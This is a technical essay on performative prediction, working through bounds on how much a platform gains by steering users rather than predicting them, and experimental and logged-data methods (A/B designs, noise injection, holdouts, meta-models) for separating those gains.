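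If we match each person in the present population with themselves under any available action, the average distance is at most P, by the definition of power. The smallest average distance over all matchings is therefore also at most P. Any two populations the firm can produce are at most 2P apart, because each is at most P from the present one. Each of the two brackets is then at most L × 2P, so their sum is at most 4LP.

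On the platform, θ_SL = 0.2 has a live loss of 0.19 and the optimum has a live loss of 0.17, so ex-post optimisation gains 0.02. The most extreme model, which forecasts 90% for a fan, determines L. Its loss is 0.01 if the fan watches and 0.81 if not, a difference of 0.8, which is the largest for any model in the range. With L = 0.8 and P = 0.1, the limit is 4 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.32.

This limit is correct but useless as a forecast. It guarantees only that the trained model's loss is at most 0.49, while forecasting 50% for everyone never gives a loss above 0.25. The limit is loose because of how the proof treats the three brackets, whose actual values are −0.02, −0.04 and 0.08, for a sum of 0.02. The first bracket is the trained model's steering gain with its sign reversed, and the last is the optimal model's steering gain. The proof replaces the middle bracket with zero and allows for the first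 to be a rise in loss, though here it was a fall. It also allows for training data from any past model. Here the data came from the present model, so each population in the comparison is at most P from the training data, and the limit drops to 2LP = 0.16.

If viewers responded a tenth as strongly, P would be 0.01 and 4LP would fall tenfold, to 0.032, but the actual gain would fall almost two hundredfold, to about 0.0001. When people respond weakly, the optimal model is nearly the same as the trained one, and both steer by nearly the same amount. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that the limit is not necessarily tight for every loss.

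Hardt and colleagues also bound the distance between the two models' parameters when the loss is strongly convex. The distance is at most the square root of 8LP/γ, where γ measures how sharply the loss curves. For the platform, γ = 2 and the bound is 0.57. The models are actually 0.2 apart, and the whole range of available models is only 0.4 wide, so the bound rules out none of them.

Both results need a finite L. L is finite for squared error on a yes-or-no outcome, but not for squared error on hours watched unless the hours have an upper limit.

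### Features that move while outcomes stay put

Power must cover everything in the loss, a requirement that is easy to overlook. In a version of the creator example, a channel holds its audience more often than not if its videos naturally run longer than 40 minutes. Padding the videos does not change whether the audience stays. The platform wants to promote channels that will hold their audience, and a model trained on the existing data sets the cutoff at 40 minutes.

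Channels that naturally run 35 to 40 minutes then pad their videos and get promoted, though most of them will lose their audience. If the platform raises the cut to 45, those channels stop padding, and the ones that run 40 to 45 minutes pad instead. The platform then promotes the same channels it would have chosen if no one padded. Hardt and colleagues derive that, for any such threshold, the ex-post cut is higher than the ex-ante cut by exactly the amount people are willing to move.

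In this case no audience behaves differently, so the platform's power is zero when measured on outcomes alone. Ex-post optimisation still gains something because the features moved, but putting that zero into the inequality would imply no gain. A claim that low power leaves little room for steering therefore depends on having measured changes in both outcomes and features.

### Capacity and realised gain

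Power also directly limits each model's steering gain. If the baseline is the model now in use, every available model produces a population within P of the present one, so no steering gain can exceed LP. For the platform, this limit is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, which equals the steering gain of the optimal model. A firm with no power cannot have a steering gain, so any real fall in its loss comes from better prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a firm to a price taker, a seller too small to affect the market price, and a firm with power to a price maker.

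But power does not guarantee a steering gain, because movement can raise the loss. Suppose viewers react against forecasts, so that each point added to a forecast moves them a quarter of a point the other way. A forecast of 90% for fans would then cut their viewing from 70% to 60%. Viewers still move by 10 points, so P is still 0.1. But the model's loss rises from 0.25 on the original viewers to 0.33 on the viewers it produces, so its steering gain is −0.08. Every other model in the range above the flat forecast also has a negative steering gain.

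Ex-post optimisation still helps this platform a little. Ordinary training again gives a forecast of 70% for fans, with a live loss of 0.23. The optimal forecast is about 63%, with a loss of about 0.223. The loss falls by about 0.007 because the platform disturbs its viewers less. A firm can thus benefit from anticipating people's response even when any steering available to it makes its predictions worse.

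A firm may also have used its power already. If viewers follow the forecasts and the platform now uses θ = 0.4, it could still move everyone by 10 points by returning to the flat forecast, so P is 0.1 again. Yet the platform is already at the optimum, so no change of model would lower its loss. If it used θ = 0.2 instead, fans would be at 75% and no model in the range could move them by more than 5 points, so P would be 0.05. The outcomes at the two ends of the range would then be 2P apart, which is why the proof needs the factor of two.

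Performative power is therefore a capacity measured from the firm's current position. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that the same definition can also measure the effect of something a firm has already done. The action set then contains only that action, and P is the average distance the action moved people. To turn that distance into a steering gain, an analyst still has to compute the loss on the populations before and after the action.

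Accuracy need not be the firm's aim, either. Hardt and colleagues extend the distinction between optimising on present data and optimising after the response to any objective. A platform paid by the hour watched might use all its power to lengthen viewing and accept worse predictions. Its steering gain in squared error would be small or negative, and an analyst who looked only at that figure would miss most of how the platform was using its power.

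### One person, two outcomes

The definition compares a person's data under the present model with the same person's data under another, but no experiment can observe both. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) describes an A/B test in which 50% of users click under the old design and 50% under the new one. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have won over every user who would not have clicked and lost every user who would have. The test results are identical in both cases, and a larger test would not help tell them apart.

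Kallus proves that even unlimited experimental data cannot determine the fraction of people a change makes worse off, except in degenerate cases where people with the same features all have the same outcome in at least one arm. But the data do bound this fraction. If a change raises a group's rate from p to q, the fraction who switch from yes to no is between zero and the smaller of p and 1 − q.

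When the platform raises the share of fans who watch from 70% to 80%, up to 20% of fans might stop watching. If nobody stops, the platform has persuaded 10% of fans to start. If 20% stop, it must have persuaded 30% to start. The share of fans whose behaviour changed is therefore between 10% and 50%, and the same range applies to the other viewers.

This matters for performative power if z(u) records whether a person watched. The formula averages over chance but takes as given how the two outcomes are related. An analyst who simulates each viewer twice with fresh random numbers, or compares what a viewer did on two different evenings, assumes the outcomes are independent, perhaps without noticing.

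| Model the platform switches to | Fewest viewers who could change | Viewers who change if the outcomes are independent | Most viewers who could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat forecast kept (θ = 0) | 0 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary training (θ = 0.2) | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Optimal model (θ = 0.4) | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

In the first row the platform does nothing. A fan watches with probability 0.7 each time, so two independent draws differ with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. The same calculation gives 0.42 for the others. The independent column also ranks the models backwards. Its figure is highest for the action that leaves everyone alone and falls as the platform steers more, because two draws match more often when one outcome is much more likely than the other. An analyst who used this column would report a power of 0.42.

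Statisticians call a quantity like this partially identified, meaning that different joint distributions of the two outcomes can give it different values while producing the same observable data (*Statistical Inference in Causal Partial Identification with Smooth Densities*, 2026). *Tightening Causal Bounds via Covariate-Aware Optimal Transport* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes the general case, in which the data only place the average of any function of both outcomes within an interval. The lower end of the interval is the smallest average that any matching of the two groups can give.

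When the measure of change is a distance, that lower end is the Wasserstein distance from the proof. The proof used P only to limit how far apart two populations are, and an experiment can measure how far apart they are, at least for the actions it tries. The joint-outcome problem therefore doesn't invalidate the limit on ex-post gains, which still holds if P is replaced by the largest Wasserstein distance between the present population and any the firm could produce. For the platform, that distance is 0.1.

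### Probabilities as data, and differences in averages

One remedy is to record how likely a person was to do something instead of whether they did it. Hardt and colleagues do this when they analyse how a platform arranges content, where z(u) lists the probabilities that viewer u will consume each item. A fan's probability for the recommended video rises from 0.7 to 0.8 under the optimal model and stays at 0.7 if the platform does nothing, so an action without effect scores zero.

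Their distance adds up the changes over the whole list. If the list has one entry for watching and one for not watching, a change of 10 points counts twice and P becomes 0.2. The Lipschitz constant halves to 0.4, so LP stays at 0.08. A figure for power can therefore be interpreted only if the distance is stated, and two firms' figures can be compared only if they use the same distance.

Probabilities also have a weakness, because nobody can observe a single viewer's probability. If 70% of fans watch, each fan may have a 70% chance of watching, or seven in ten may be certain to watch and the rest certain not to. In the second case, each person's probability is 0 or 1 and the original difficulty returns. Data can supply only the average rate for people who share certain features, and opposite changes among those people cancel out in that average.

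The other remedy is to accept the cancellation and report the result as a lower bound. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured the power of search engines with a yes-or-no outcome of this kind: whether a user clicks a particular result. Since they could not show one query under two arrangements at once, they assigned each query an arrangement at random and compared the average click rates. The size of the difference cannot exceed the power, because the absolute value of an average never exceeds the average of the absolute values. If 30% of all fans start watching and 20% stop, the rate moves by 10 points although half of all fans changed. The difference equals the share who changed only when they all changed in the same direction.

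Comparing averages within each group gives a better lower bound on the average squared change than comparing overall averages. Lin and colleagues construct a case with two groups in which treatment raises one group's average outcome from −1 to 1 and lowers the other's from 1 to −1, while leaving the overall distribution of outcomes unchanged. The smallest average squared change consistent with the data is 0 if the groups are ignored and 4 if they are used. Similarly, half of all viewers on the platform watch under every model, so an analyst who does not know who the fans are would find no effect.

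### What a tested action can establish

The supremum adds a second gap because an experiment measures the effects of only the actions someone tried, while the firm's power is the largest effect over all the actions it could take. On the platform, testing only the ordinary model would show a movement of 5 points, half the true figure. Testing more actions can raise the lower bound, but no finite set of tests can rule out an untried action with a larger effect unless some assumption connects the untried actions to the tried ones.

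An investigator can show that a firm has power with only a lower bound on P. But to conclude from the inequality PR(θ_SL) ≤ PR(θ_PO) + 4LP that a firm has little to gain from steering, an analyst needs a small upper bound on P, which neither of the remedies above provides. Substituting a measured 0.05 for P would give a limit that the true gain might exceed.

An upper limit on performative power requires knowledge of the participants. Hardt and colleagues derive one by assuming that nobody will go to more trouble to adapt than the service is worth to them. Power is then at most the average of the furthest each participant would be willing to move. If creators will add or cut up to 5 minutes, no rule can move a channel more than 5 minutes from its natural video length, or more than 10 from a length it has already adjusted. This gives a limit on the platform's power over video length without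 an experiment, but the limit is only as accurate as the 5-minute figure.

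## What experiment would separate the two gains?

A team that launches a new model usually has two estimates of its loss. The offline loss, computed on records from before the launch, estimates R(φ, θ), the new model's loss on people who saw the old one. The live loss, computed on what people did after the launch, estimates R(θ, θ). The offline loss minus the live loss combines the steering gain with the effects of everything else that changed between the two periods.

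Suppose a popular series starts while the video platform is rolling out its optimal model, and μ, the difference that exists without the forecast's influence, rises from 0.20 to 0.24. Under the flat forecast 74% of fans would watch, and under the new display 84% do. The new model's live loss is 0.138. Subtracting this from its offline loss of 0.25 gives a naive estimate of 0.112 for the steering gain. The true gain is 0.08, and the series accounts for the other 0.032.

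Overfitting biases the naive estimate in the opposite direction. A model fits the noise in its training records along with the lasting patterns, so the offline loss comes out too low if the team computes it on those same records. It also comes out too low if the team tries many versions on one test set and keeps the best. If the offline loss were 0.032 too low, the error would exactly cancel the effect of the series, and the naive estimate would be correct by coincidence.

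The model's own influence can also make the live loss higher than the offline loss, which a team might easily mistake for overfitting. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) consider outcomes that shift by α points for each point of prediction, with the same noise as before. They prove that the model that best fits the old data must do worse once the deployed predictions change. Its squared loss rises by α² times the average squared change in those predictions.

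On the platform, the noise changes too. Ordinary training gives a forecast of 70% for fans, and α is 0.25, so the formula predicts a rise of 0.0625 × 0.04 = 0.0025. The avoidable error does rise by that amount, but the noise falls by 0.0225 because viewers have moved away from an even split, so the live loss is 0.02 below the offline loss.

Monitoring software doesn't solve the problem either. Many companies run drift detectors, which raise an alarm when incoming data stop resembling earlier data. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes intrinsic drift, which comes from outside, from performative drift, which a model's predictions cause. It points out that ordinary detectors cannot identify which kind set off the alarm.

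### Two arms, with both models scored in each

Measuring both losses at the same time on comparable people would separate the two gains. The following design comes from the definitions of the four losses, not from a published protocol.

The platform randomly assigns each viewer to one of two arms. For every viewer, it computes and stores both the old model's forecast and the new model's forecast. It then arranges the page using only the old model's forecast in one arm and only the new model's in the other. After viewers respond, the platform scores both stored forecasts against what each viewer did. The arm with the old display gives R(φ, φ) and R(φ, θ), and the arm with the new display gives R(θ, φ) and R(θ, θ).

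| | Old display, flat forecast scored | Old display, new model scored | New display, flat forecast scored | New display, new model scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside change | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Popular series starts | 0.25 | 0.218 | 0.25 | 0.138 |

From the four losses in a row, the analyst can compute the split in either order, the Shapley average and the interaction.

The series reaches both arms when it starts, so the steering gain is still 0.08 if the model is changed first. The learning gain rises from 0 to 0.032 because the series has moved fans who never saw the new display closer to the new model's forecast of 90%. The new model does predict these fans better than the flat forecast, but this was luck, since the team had finalized the model before the series began.

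An ordinary A/B test scores each arm only with the model used in that arm, so it measures the total gain but can't split it into accuracy and steering. Scoring each arm with the other model too takes some computation but no additional viewers.

The four numbers measure what they should only if the platform gets three details right. It has to keep the hidden forecast from staff and other software as well as from viewers, because anything that acts on the forecast makes it part of the treatment. It should also freeze both models during the experiment, for reasons given below under shared training data. And if people change their features in response to a model, as the creators who pad their videos do, the platform has to compute both forecasts from the changed features, because forecasts from the old ones would leave out that part of the steering.

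*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) defines two related effects on average outcomes instead of on losses. The deployment effect compares outcomes with and without publishing a system's predictions to the people who act on them. The retraining effect compares outcomes under a retrained model with outcomes under its predecessor. To measure both effects, a platform can add a third arm with no personal forecasts and score all its models there too.

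### How many people the test needs

The steering gain is the difference between the new model's average loss in the two arms. For each viewer, that loss is 0.01 if the viewer does the likelier thing according to the model and 0.81 otherwise. Its variance is 0.8² × p(1 − p), where p is the share of viewers who do the likelier thing. That gives 0.64 × 0.21 = 0.134 under the old display and 0.64 × 0.16 = 0.102 under the new one. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain at 5% significance, the standard formula for the number of people in each arm is

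n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.134 + 0.102) / 0.08² ≈ 290.

A test of this size can show that the steering gain is probably not zero, but it would measure the gain imprecisely. The 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.056 on either side of the estimate. Narrowing that margin to 0.01 would take about 9,100 people per arm.

Detecting steering from a small release takes far more people. Moving from θ = 0.30 to θ = 0.35 produces a steering gain of 0.00875, and detecting it takes about 17,000 people per arm. A firm that ships a small change every week could test each one properly, find no significant steering in any, and still have steered its users substantially by the end of the year.

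### Adding noise to live predictions

Some firms would rather not run a full second display, or don't know every way a model's output feeds back into it. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, give the example of a search engine with a news classifier. When the engine features high-scoring results, they get more clicks, which raise their scores the next day. In a large company, many such models feed into one another, and nobody can list every loop.

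Their test adds a small random number ν to each live prediction and then checks whether the model's next prediction depends on ν. Today's and tomorrow's predictions are nearly always correlated, with or without feedback. But the random number has no connection to anything except through the published prediction, so any dependence on it must be feedback. If each point of published prediction raises the next prediction by β points, a regression of the next prediction on ν estimates β, with standard error

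√( Var(next prediction) / (n × Var(ν)) ).

Halving the size of the noise requires four times as much data for the same precision. Comparing only cases whose predictions today are similar reduces the variance in the numerator. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) explains that adding more noise improves the measurement of the feedback but worsens the predictions that users receive.

Wager and colleagues tried the method on a classifier from a working search engine, but they simulated the feedback. They fit the classifier to half of about 100,000 historical records and altered the rest according to six invented rules. They added noise over five simulated time periods and recovered the approximate shape of the feedback, even though the invented rules broke the method's assumption that feedback is added to the next prediction. The test shows that the statistics can work at a realistic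 scale, but it did not measure how much feedback the search engine had.

The method also shows only how feedback varies with the prediction, not its overall level. Wager and colleagues set its average to zero by convention. The method alone therefore cannot show what would have happened if nobody had published any predictions, which is the baseline needed to measure a deployment effect.

A more serious limit here is that the method examines later predictions, but steering may show up only in outcomes. On the platform, fans stay fans whatever they watch, so a frozen model would make the same forecast for them tomorrow, with or without noise. The test would find no feedback even though the steering gain is 0.08. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang point out more generally that sequences of predictions alone cannot reveal a prediction's effect on an outcome.

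The platform can fix this by regressing what viewers did on the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and the analyst accounts for who is a fan, detecting the response of a quarter of a point per point of noise takes about 10,500 viewers, compared with 580 in the two-arm test. But each viewer's display changes only slightly, and the live loss rises by only about 0.001. Calculating the steering gain from this response requires assuming that viewers respond to a 40-point change at the same rate as to a 5-point change. Under that assumption, the formula 2εθ(θ − φ) gives the correct gain of 0.08.

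### Randomising predictions before there is a model

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose Outcome Performativity A/B Detection (OPAB), a test for an organisation that is still collecting its labelled training data. For each person, the organisation tosses a coin to predict yes or no, acts on that prediction, and records the outcome. It then uses a chi-squared test to check whether outcomes differ between the two groups.

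The coin flip is necessary because real predictors sort people by their likely outcomes. Applicants whom a loan officer marks as risky will probably default more often than others even if the mark has no effect on them.

If the outcome occurs at rate a after one prediction and rate b after the other, Gower-Winter and Krempl estimate the number of people per group as

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²].

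For rates of 50% and 60%, the formula gives about 190 people per group, and for 50% and 51%, about 19,200. It sets the expected test statistic equal to the significance threshold, so a study of that size detects the effect only about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it requires roughly twice as many people.

The same formula holds when a person's features also affect the outcome. When only wrong predictions change what happens, the experiment generally needs fewer people. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the people available. They suggest that if such effects matter and further trials would be costly or unethical, deploying a model may be inappropriate unless another method can detect them.

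They also compared OPAB with a before-and-after test, which looks for a change in the share of true positives that a deployed model catches. This test was less consistent, partly because in their simulations the model affected only the people it misclassified, and an accurate model misclassifies few. They had to rebuild the test from a written description, so the comparison may not be exact.

For real data, they used records from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion retailer that had randomised where recommended items appeared on the page. They treated left or right placement as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Placement affected clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not detectably in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect in the men's section was tiny, and tests on samples of 100,000 detected it only 52% of the time. Placement is also a weak example of prediction changing behaviour,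 because a position on a page is not a forecast about anyone.

OPAB assumes that predictions affect everyone in roughly the same way. If the platform used it, the viewing rate would be 62.5% among people with a forecast of 100% and 37.5% among people with a forecast of 0%, and about 60 people per group would give 80% power. But if fans followed the forecast and other viewers reacted against it equally strongly, both groups would average 50% and OPAB would detect no effect. Gower-Winter and Krempl accept that only a positive result is informative in such cases. Delayed outcomes and unreliable labels also cause errors.

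A positive result shows that outcomes respond to predictions, but it doesn't measure the steering gain, which depends on which predictions a particular model makes for which people. Another drawback of randomizing is that some applicants will get worse terms, or some patients different care, purely by chance.

OPAB covers only outcomes. To detect changes in who turns up, Gower-Winter and colleagues developed a different test, CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection. It divides the range of a feature into bands, gives every case in a band the same prediction regardless of the model, and swaps the predictions at regular intervals. If cases in a band become more common after one prediction and rarer after the other, the predictions are changing the population. In simulations, longer intervals detected more of the real effects. The false alarm rate was between 0% and 20%, which Gower-Winter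 and colleagues consider low, although their significance threshold was 1%. Another major drawback on a real service is that a share of cases would have to get a prediction that has nothing to do with them.

### When one arm affects the other

Random assignment gives the right answer only if one person's treatment does not affect other people's outcomes. Statisticians call such effects interference, and they can make gains from steering look like gains from learning.

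For instance, viewers may respond partly to their own display and partly to what their friends watch. Suppose the quarter-point response splits into 0.15 from a viewer's own forecast and 0.10 from the average forecast across all viewers. In an experiment with half the viewers in each arm, 78% of fans watch under the new display, and 72% watch under the old one because some of their friends have the new display. The new model's loss is 0.186 in its own arm and 0.234 in the other.

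| | Learning gain | Steering gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone switches to the new model | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| What the half-and-half experiment gives | 0.016 | 0.048 | 0.064 |

The experiment understates the steering by 40%. It also shows a learning gain that doesn't exist, because the viewers under the old display, who were supposed to be unaffected, have already moved towards the new forecast. Changing the share of viewers in each arm would not bring the steering estimate closer to 0.08, because friends affect both arms equally. But it would change how much the viewers under the old display watch, so the platform can check for interference by looking for that change during the rollout.

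In markets, by contrast, an experiment usually overstates the effect. If it raises prices on half the listings on a rental site, some guests book the other half instead. The more expensive listings lose bookings and the others gain them, so the difference between the two groups is larger than the drop in bookings would be if every price rose.

Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*, measured this on Airbnb, the home-rental marketplace. They grouped similar listings into clusters, based on which listings guests had viewed in the same search session. In a quarter of the clusters they randomised guest fees listing by listing, and in the rest they randomised whole clusters. For established hosts, the treatment raised the fee and the control lowered it. Randomising by listing gave an estimated loss of 0.207 bookings per listing,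 on a scale they altered to protect Airbnb's figures. By comparing the two designs, they estimated that 32.60% of that loss was due to interference, which they treat as a lower bound.

Cluster randomisation greatly reduces statistical power. Holtz and colleagues ran a second experiment, on the prices that Airbnb suggests to hosts. They measured a loss of 0.106 bookings per listing when they randomised by listing and no significant loss when they randomised by cluster. The point estimate attributed 54.16% of the effect to interference, but the difference between the designs was not significant, because the experiment had too little power to confirm even that much interference. Hosts may ignore a suggested price, which dilutes the effect.

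Clustering also increases the sample needed for the two-arm test. If viewers are in clusters of 100, and 5% of the variation in the new model's loss lies between clusters, each arm needs about 1,700 people, in about 17 clusters, instead of 290. The clusters also have to contain most of the friendships or purchases that cause the interference, and a firm seldom knows in advance where those are.

A small test can also miss an effect that exists only when the firm treats everyone. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) describes a platform that boosts 1% of its new content. Those items rise above everything else, but if the platform boosted all new content, the items would compete with one another and none would rise as far. An outsider's experiment that randomises search rankings for a few volunteers has a similar limitation, because websites won't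 adapt to a change that only those volunteers see.

### Shared training data

During an A/B test, recommenders usually retrain on records from both arms, so each algorithm learns from people the other served. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error "symbiosis bias".

Brennan and colleagues found signs of it in a test on a large production recommender, which assigned whole countries to an algorithm that promoted recently published content. Among countries that kept the old algorithm, viewing of recent content was higher where people's tastes overlapped more with those in the treated countries. This is probably because the shared system had learned from treated users which new items were worth recommending. The evidence is a correlation from a before-and-after comparison, and they say it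 is not fully rigorous.

Li and colleagues show that sharing data can even reverse which algorithm looks better. They study bandit algorithms, which repeatedly choose among options and learn from the results. A greedy algorithm always picks the option with the best average so far. On its own it can settle permanently on a poor option, so its losses relative to the best option grow in proportion to time.

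If the greedy algorithm runs beside one that experiments, it learns from those experiments without bearing the losses they cause, and its own expected losses stop growing. The greedy algorithm then wins the test, although it would do much worse if the company gave it to everyone. The test ranks the two algorithms wrongly when the worse one explores too little, but correctly when the worse one explores too much.

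As a check, Li and colleagues propose watching overall performance while the company moves more traffic to the apparent winner. If performance falls, the ranking is probably wrong. They justify this check mathematically, and a real platform would also have to rule out outside changes during the ramp-up.

The two-arm design freezes both models to avoid this problem. But a frozen test compares only two fixed models, and a company may want to know how two systems that keep retraining would perform. To test that, it can keep separate training data for each arm. Each algorithm then has less data to learn from, which may hurt one more than the other and introduce a new bias. Li and colleagues add that the company would have to train and store duplicate networks for every test, and large companies run many tests at once.

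Brennan and colleagues compared the options in a simulation with 100 users and 1,000 items. In the comparison they highlight, separating both the users and the items reduced the bias most, separating the data reduced it less, and randomising clusters of users reduced it least. Randomising clusters had the advantage of not creating an opposite bias from lack of data, but its estimates were less precise.

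### Slow changes in habit

People may take months to respond fully to a new system. If viewers initially respond at 0.10 points per point of forecast and only later at 0.25, a two-week test of the optimal model gives a steering gain of 0.032 instead of the eventual 0.08. Including more viewers in the test would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

The best-known case is in advertising. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes work at Google on ads blindness and sightedness, which are gradual changes in how readily users interact with the ads beside search results. A later blog post, *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), summarises the finding that showing more ads raises revenue at first, but average ad quality then drops, people look at and click on ads less, and fewer users stay. According to the post,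 Google cut advertising on mobile devices by 50% as a result. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) also describes experiments designed to track how members' behaviour changes over time under different ad loads.

The usual remedy is a long-term holdout, a random group of users whom the firm keeps on the old system for months or years. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis used such a group at Facebook in a nine-year study. He explains that platforms keep holdouts to measure the cumulative effect of many experiments that they would otherwise assess one at a time.

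A holdout preserves the original baseline population, so even a firm that updates its model weekly can measure against a fixed baseline. The firm must compute the current model's forecasts for the holdout group and store them without using them. If it records only clicks and hours for that group, it can measure the change in behaviour but not R(φ, θ).

The holdout can be small, since about 165 viewers are enough to detect the steering gain of 0.08 when nearly everyone else has the new model. But the firm has to maintain an outdated system, and its holdout users may miss years of improvements. If they leave at a higher rate than other users, those who remain are no longer comparable to the rest of the population. Friends outside the holdout can also influence the people in it, and a longer experiment gives them more time to do so.

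Habits that change slowly also weaken the switchback, a design in which a firm alternates everyone between the old system and the new one. Switching everyone together removes interference between people at any one time. But viewers carry habits from one period into the next, and demand changes with the season, so a difference between periods may not come from the system alone. Brennan and colleagues note that a switchback also puts a large share of traffic on the experimental system at once, which many companies will not accept.

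Some organisations cannot run any of these experiments. Boeken and colleagues point out that randomising the deployment of a decision system can be infeasible or unethical in settings such as healthcare, policing and child welfare. In medicine, a holdout means treating some patients without a risk score that might have helped them. An organisation that cannot experiment has only the records of what its existing system predicted and what happened next.

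## When can the division be recovered from logged data?

Suppose the video platform has run its optimal model, θ = 0.4, for a year, with no holdout and no usable records from before the launch. In the logs, 80% of fans watched the recommended videos and 20% of other viewers did. These rates depend on μ, the difference without the forecast's influence, and on ε, the strength of viewers' response. The logs determine only the sum μ + 0.4ε = 0.3, which many pairs of μ and ε satisfy.

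| μ | ε | Fans who would watch under the flat forecast | Learning gain | Steering gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 80% | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 70% | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 60% | −0.08 | 0.16 |

All three rows imply the same records, so a longer log would not help an analyst choose between them. If the response could have any strength and either sign, the steering gain could be anywhere from −0.16 to 0.64.

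One deployment supplies only two of the four losses. From the logs under θ = 0.4, the analyst can compute the new model's loss on its own viewers (0.17) and the flat forecast's loss on the same viewers (0.25). The split also needs R(φ, θ), the new model's loss on viewers under the flat forecast, and the logs contain no such viewers. Even the total gain of 0.08 is available only because a forecast of 50% has a loss of 0.25 whatever viewers do. A team planning a launch, by contrast, can compute the new model's loss on today's viewers but not on the viewers it would have after launch.

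Comparing people in the log who had high forecasts with people who had low ones doesn't recover the division either. In every row of the table, including the row where forecasts have no effect, the viewing rate is 60 percentage points higher among people with a 90% forecast than among people with a 10% forecast. This is why Gower-Winter and Krempl assign predictions by coin toss.

### What the analyst needs to estimate

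In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues ask when logs are enough. Their target is the function

M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)].

The "do" comes from causal inference and means that someone sets the prediction to ŷ, whatever the model would have produced. M(x, ŷ) is therefore the average outcome for people with features x if they received the prediction ŷ. The platform is missing M(fan, 50%), the share of fans who would watch if their forecast were 50%.

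This approach assumes that people's features don't respond to the model and that the model affects a person's outcome only through the prediction made for that person. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* explains that the second assumption makes the effect local, since changing the model's output for other people doesn't change this person's outcome. Under both assumptions, M stays the same when the firm changes its model. An analyst who knows M can therefore evaluate an undeployed model by plugging in the predictions it would make.

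In a method called predicting from predictions, the analyst uses logged records to train a second model, the meta-model, that predicts the outcome from the features and the original prediction. This is ordinary supervised learning with the original prediction as an extra input. With enough data, the meta-model recovers M if the records and the stated assumptions identify M and the analyst's class of models includes it.

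The division usually can't be recovered from logged data, because most deployed models are deterministic, so people with the same features always get the same prediction. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove this by constructing an alternative to M, h(x, ŷ) = M(x, f(x)), where f is the deployed model. This function ignores the prediction it receives and always gives the outcome that people with features x had under f. On the platform, h would be "80% of fans watch, whatever their forecast". It fits every record as well as M does, but it gives wrong outcomes for any other model if predictions affect outcomes at all. Regression has the same problem when two input columns are perfectly correlated, since no amount of data can show which one matters.

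The predictions still have to be recorded or recomputed. Without them, the relationship between features and outcomes in the log combines the direct effect of the features with the effect of the old model's predictions, and that relationship changes when the model changes. A firm can recompute the predictions later if it archived a deterministic model, but not if the model added random noise that nobody stored or if nightly retraining overwrote earlier versions. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say that benchmark datasets rarely include the predictions in force at the time, which makes these effects hard to study.

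### Predictions that vary by chance

If predictions include randomness, people with the same features receive different predictions, and the analyst can compare their outcomes. Suppose the platform tossed a coin for each fan and showed a forecast of either 85% or 95%, instead of 90%. Then 78.75% of the fans shown 85% would watch, as would 81.25% of those shown 95%. The rates differ by 2.5 points for a 10-point difference in forecast, so ε is 0.25, which matches the middle row of the table.

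That last step assumes that viewers respond linearly down to a forecast of 50%, which no fan in the log received. Without such an assumption, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues require output overlap, which means that for each person, the logged model must have had some chance of making every prediction the other model could make. Noise drawn from a distribution with no upper or lower limit, such as the Laplace noise that some systems add to protect privacy, satisfies this for every model. Bounded noise supports conclusions only about models whose predictions are close to the logged ones.

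The platform could have measured outcomes under the flat 50% forecast, without assuming a straight line, by giving that forecast to a random twentieth of its viewers. Detecting the steering gain of 0.08 with 80% probability would then take about 3,400 viewers, including about 170 given the flat forecast. This works for the same reason as the randomised designs already described, because the log contains a small holdout.

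Firms have reasons not to randomise their predictions. Random forecasts may be worth less to customers, and random credit scores would mean random interest rates, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say lenders' regulatory requirements rule out. They suggest two other sources of chance variation. A decision made after the prediction may involve a lottery, as when an institution draws lots between candidates for fairness. If the prediction affects outcomes only through that decision, the lottery is enough to recover the division. Features may also contain measurement error. Two students of equal ability can get different test scores, and so different predictions of how they will do at college. An analyst who knows how noisy the test is can use those differences, although this takes more than ordinary supervised learning.

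Many recommenders and chatbots already choose their output partly at random. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, propose also logging, for each interaction, an item the system could have shown but didn't, and how likely that item was relative to the one it showed.

Suppose the system was three times as likely to show a certain viewer a thriller as a documentary. Given that pair and those odds, chance determined which one appeared. The analyst can compare outcomes across many such pairs, weighting the records to account for the unequal odds. This doesn't require knowing why the system picked those candidates for that viewer, and it works even if unrecorded traits affected both the viewer's tastes and the choice of candidates.

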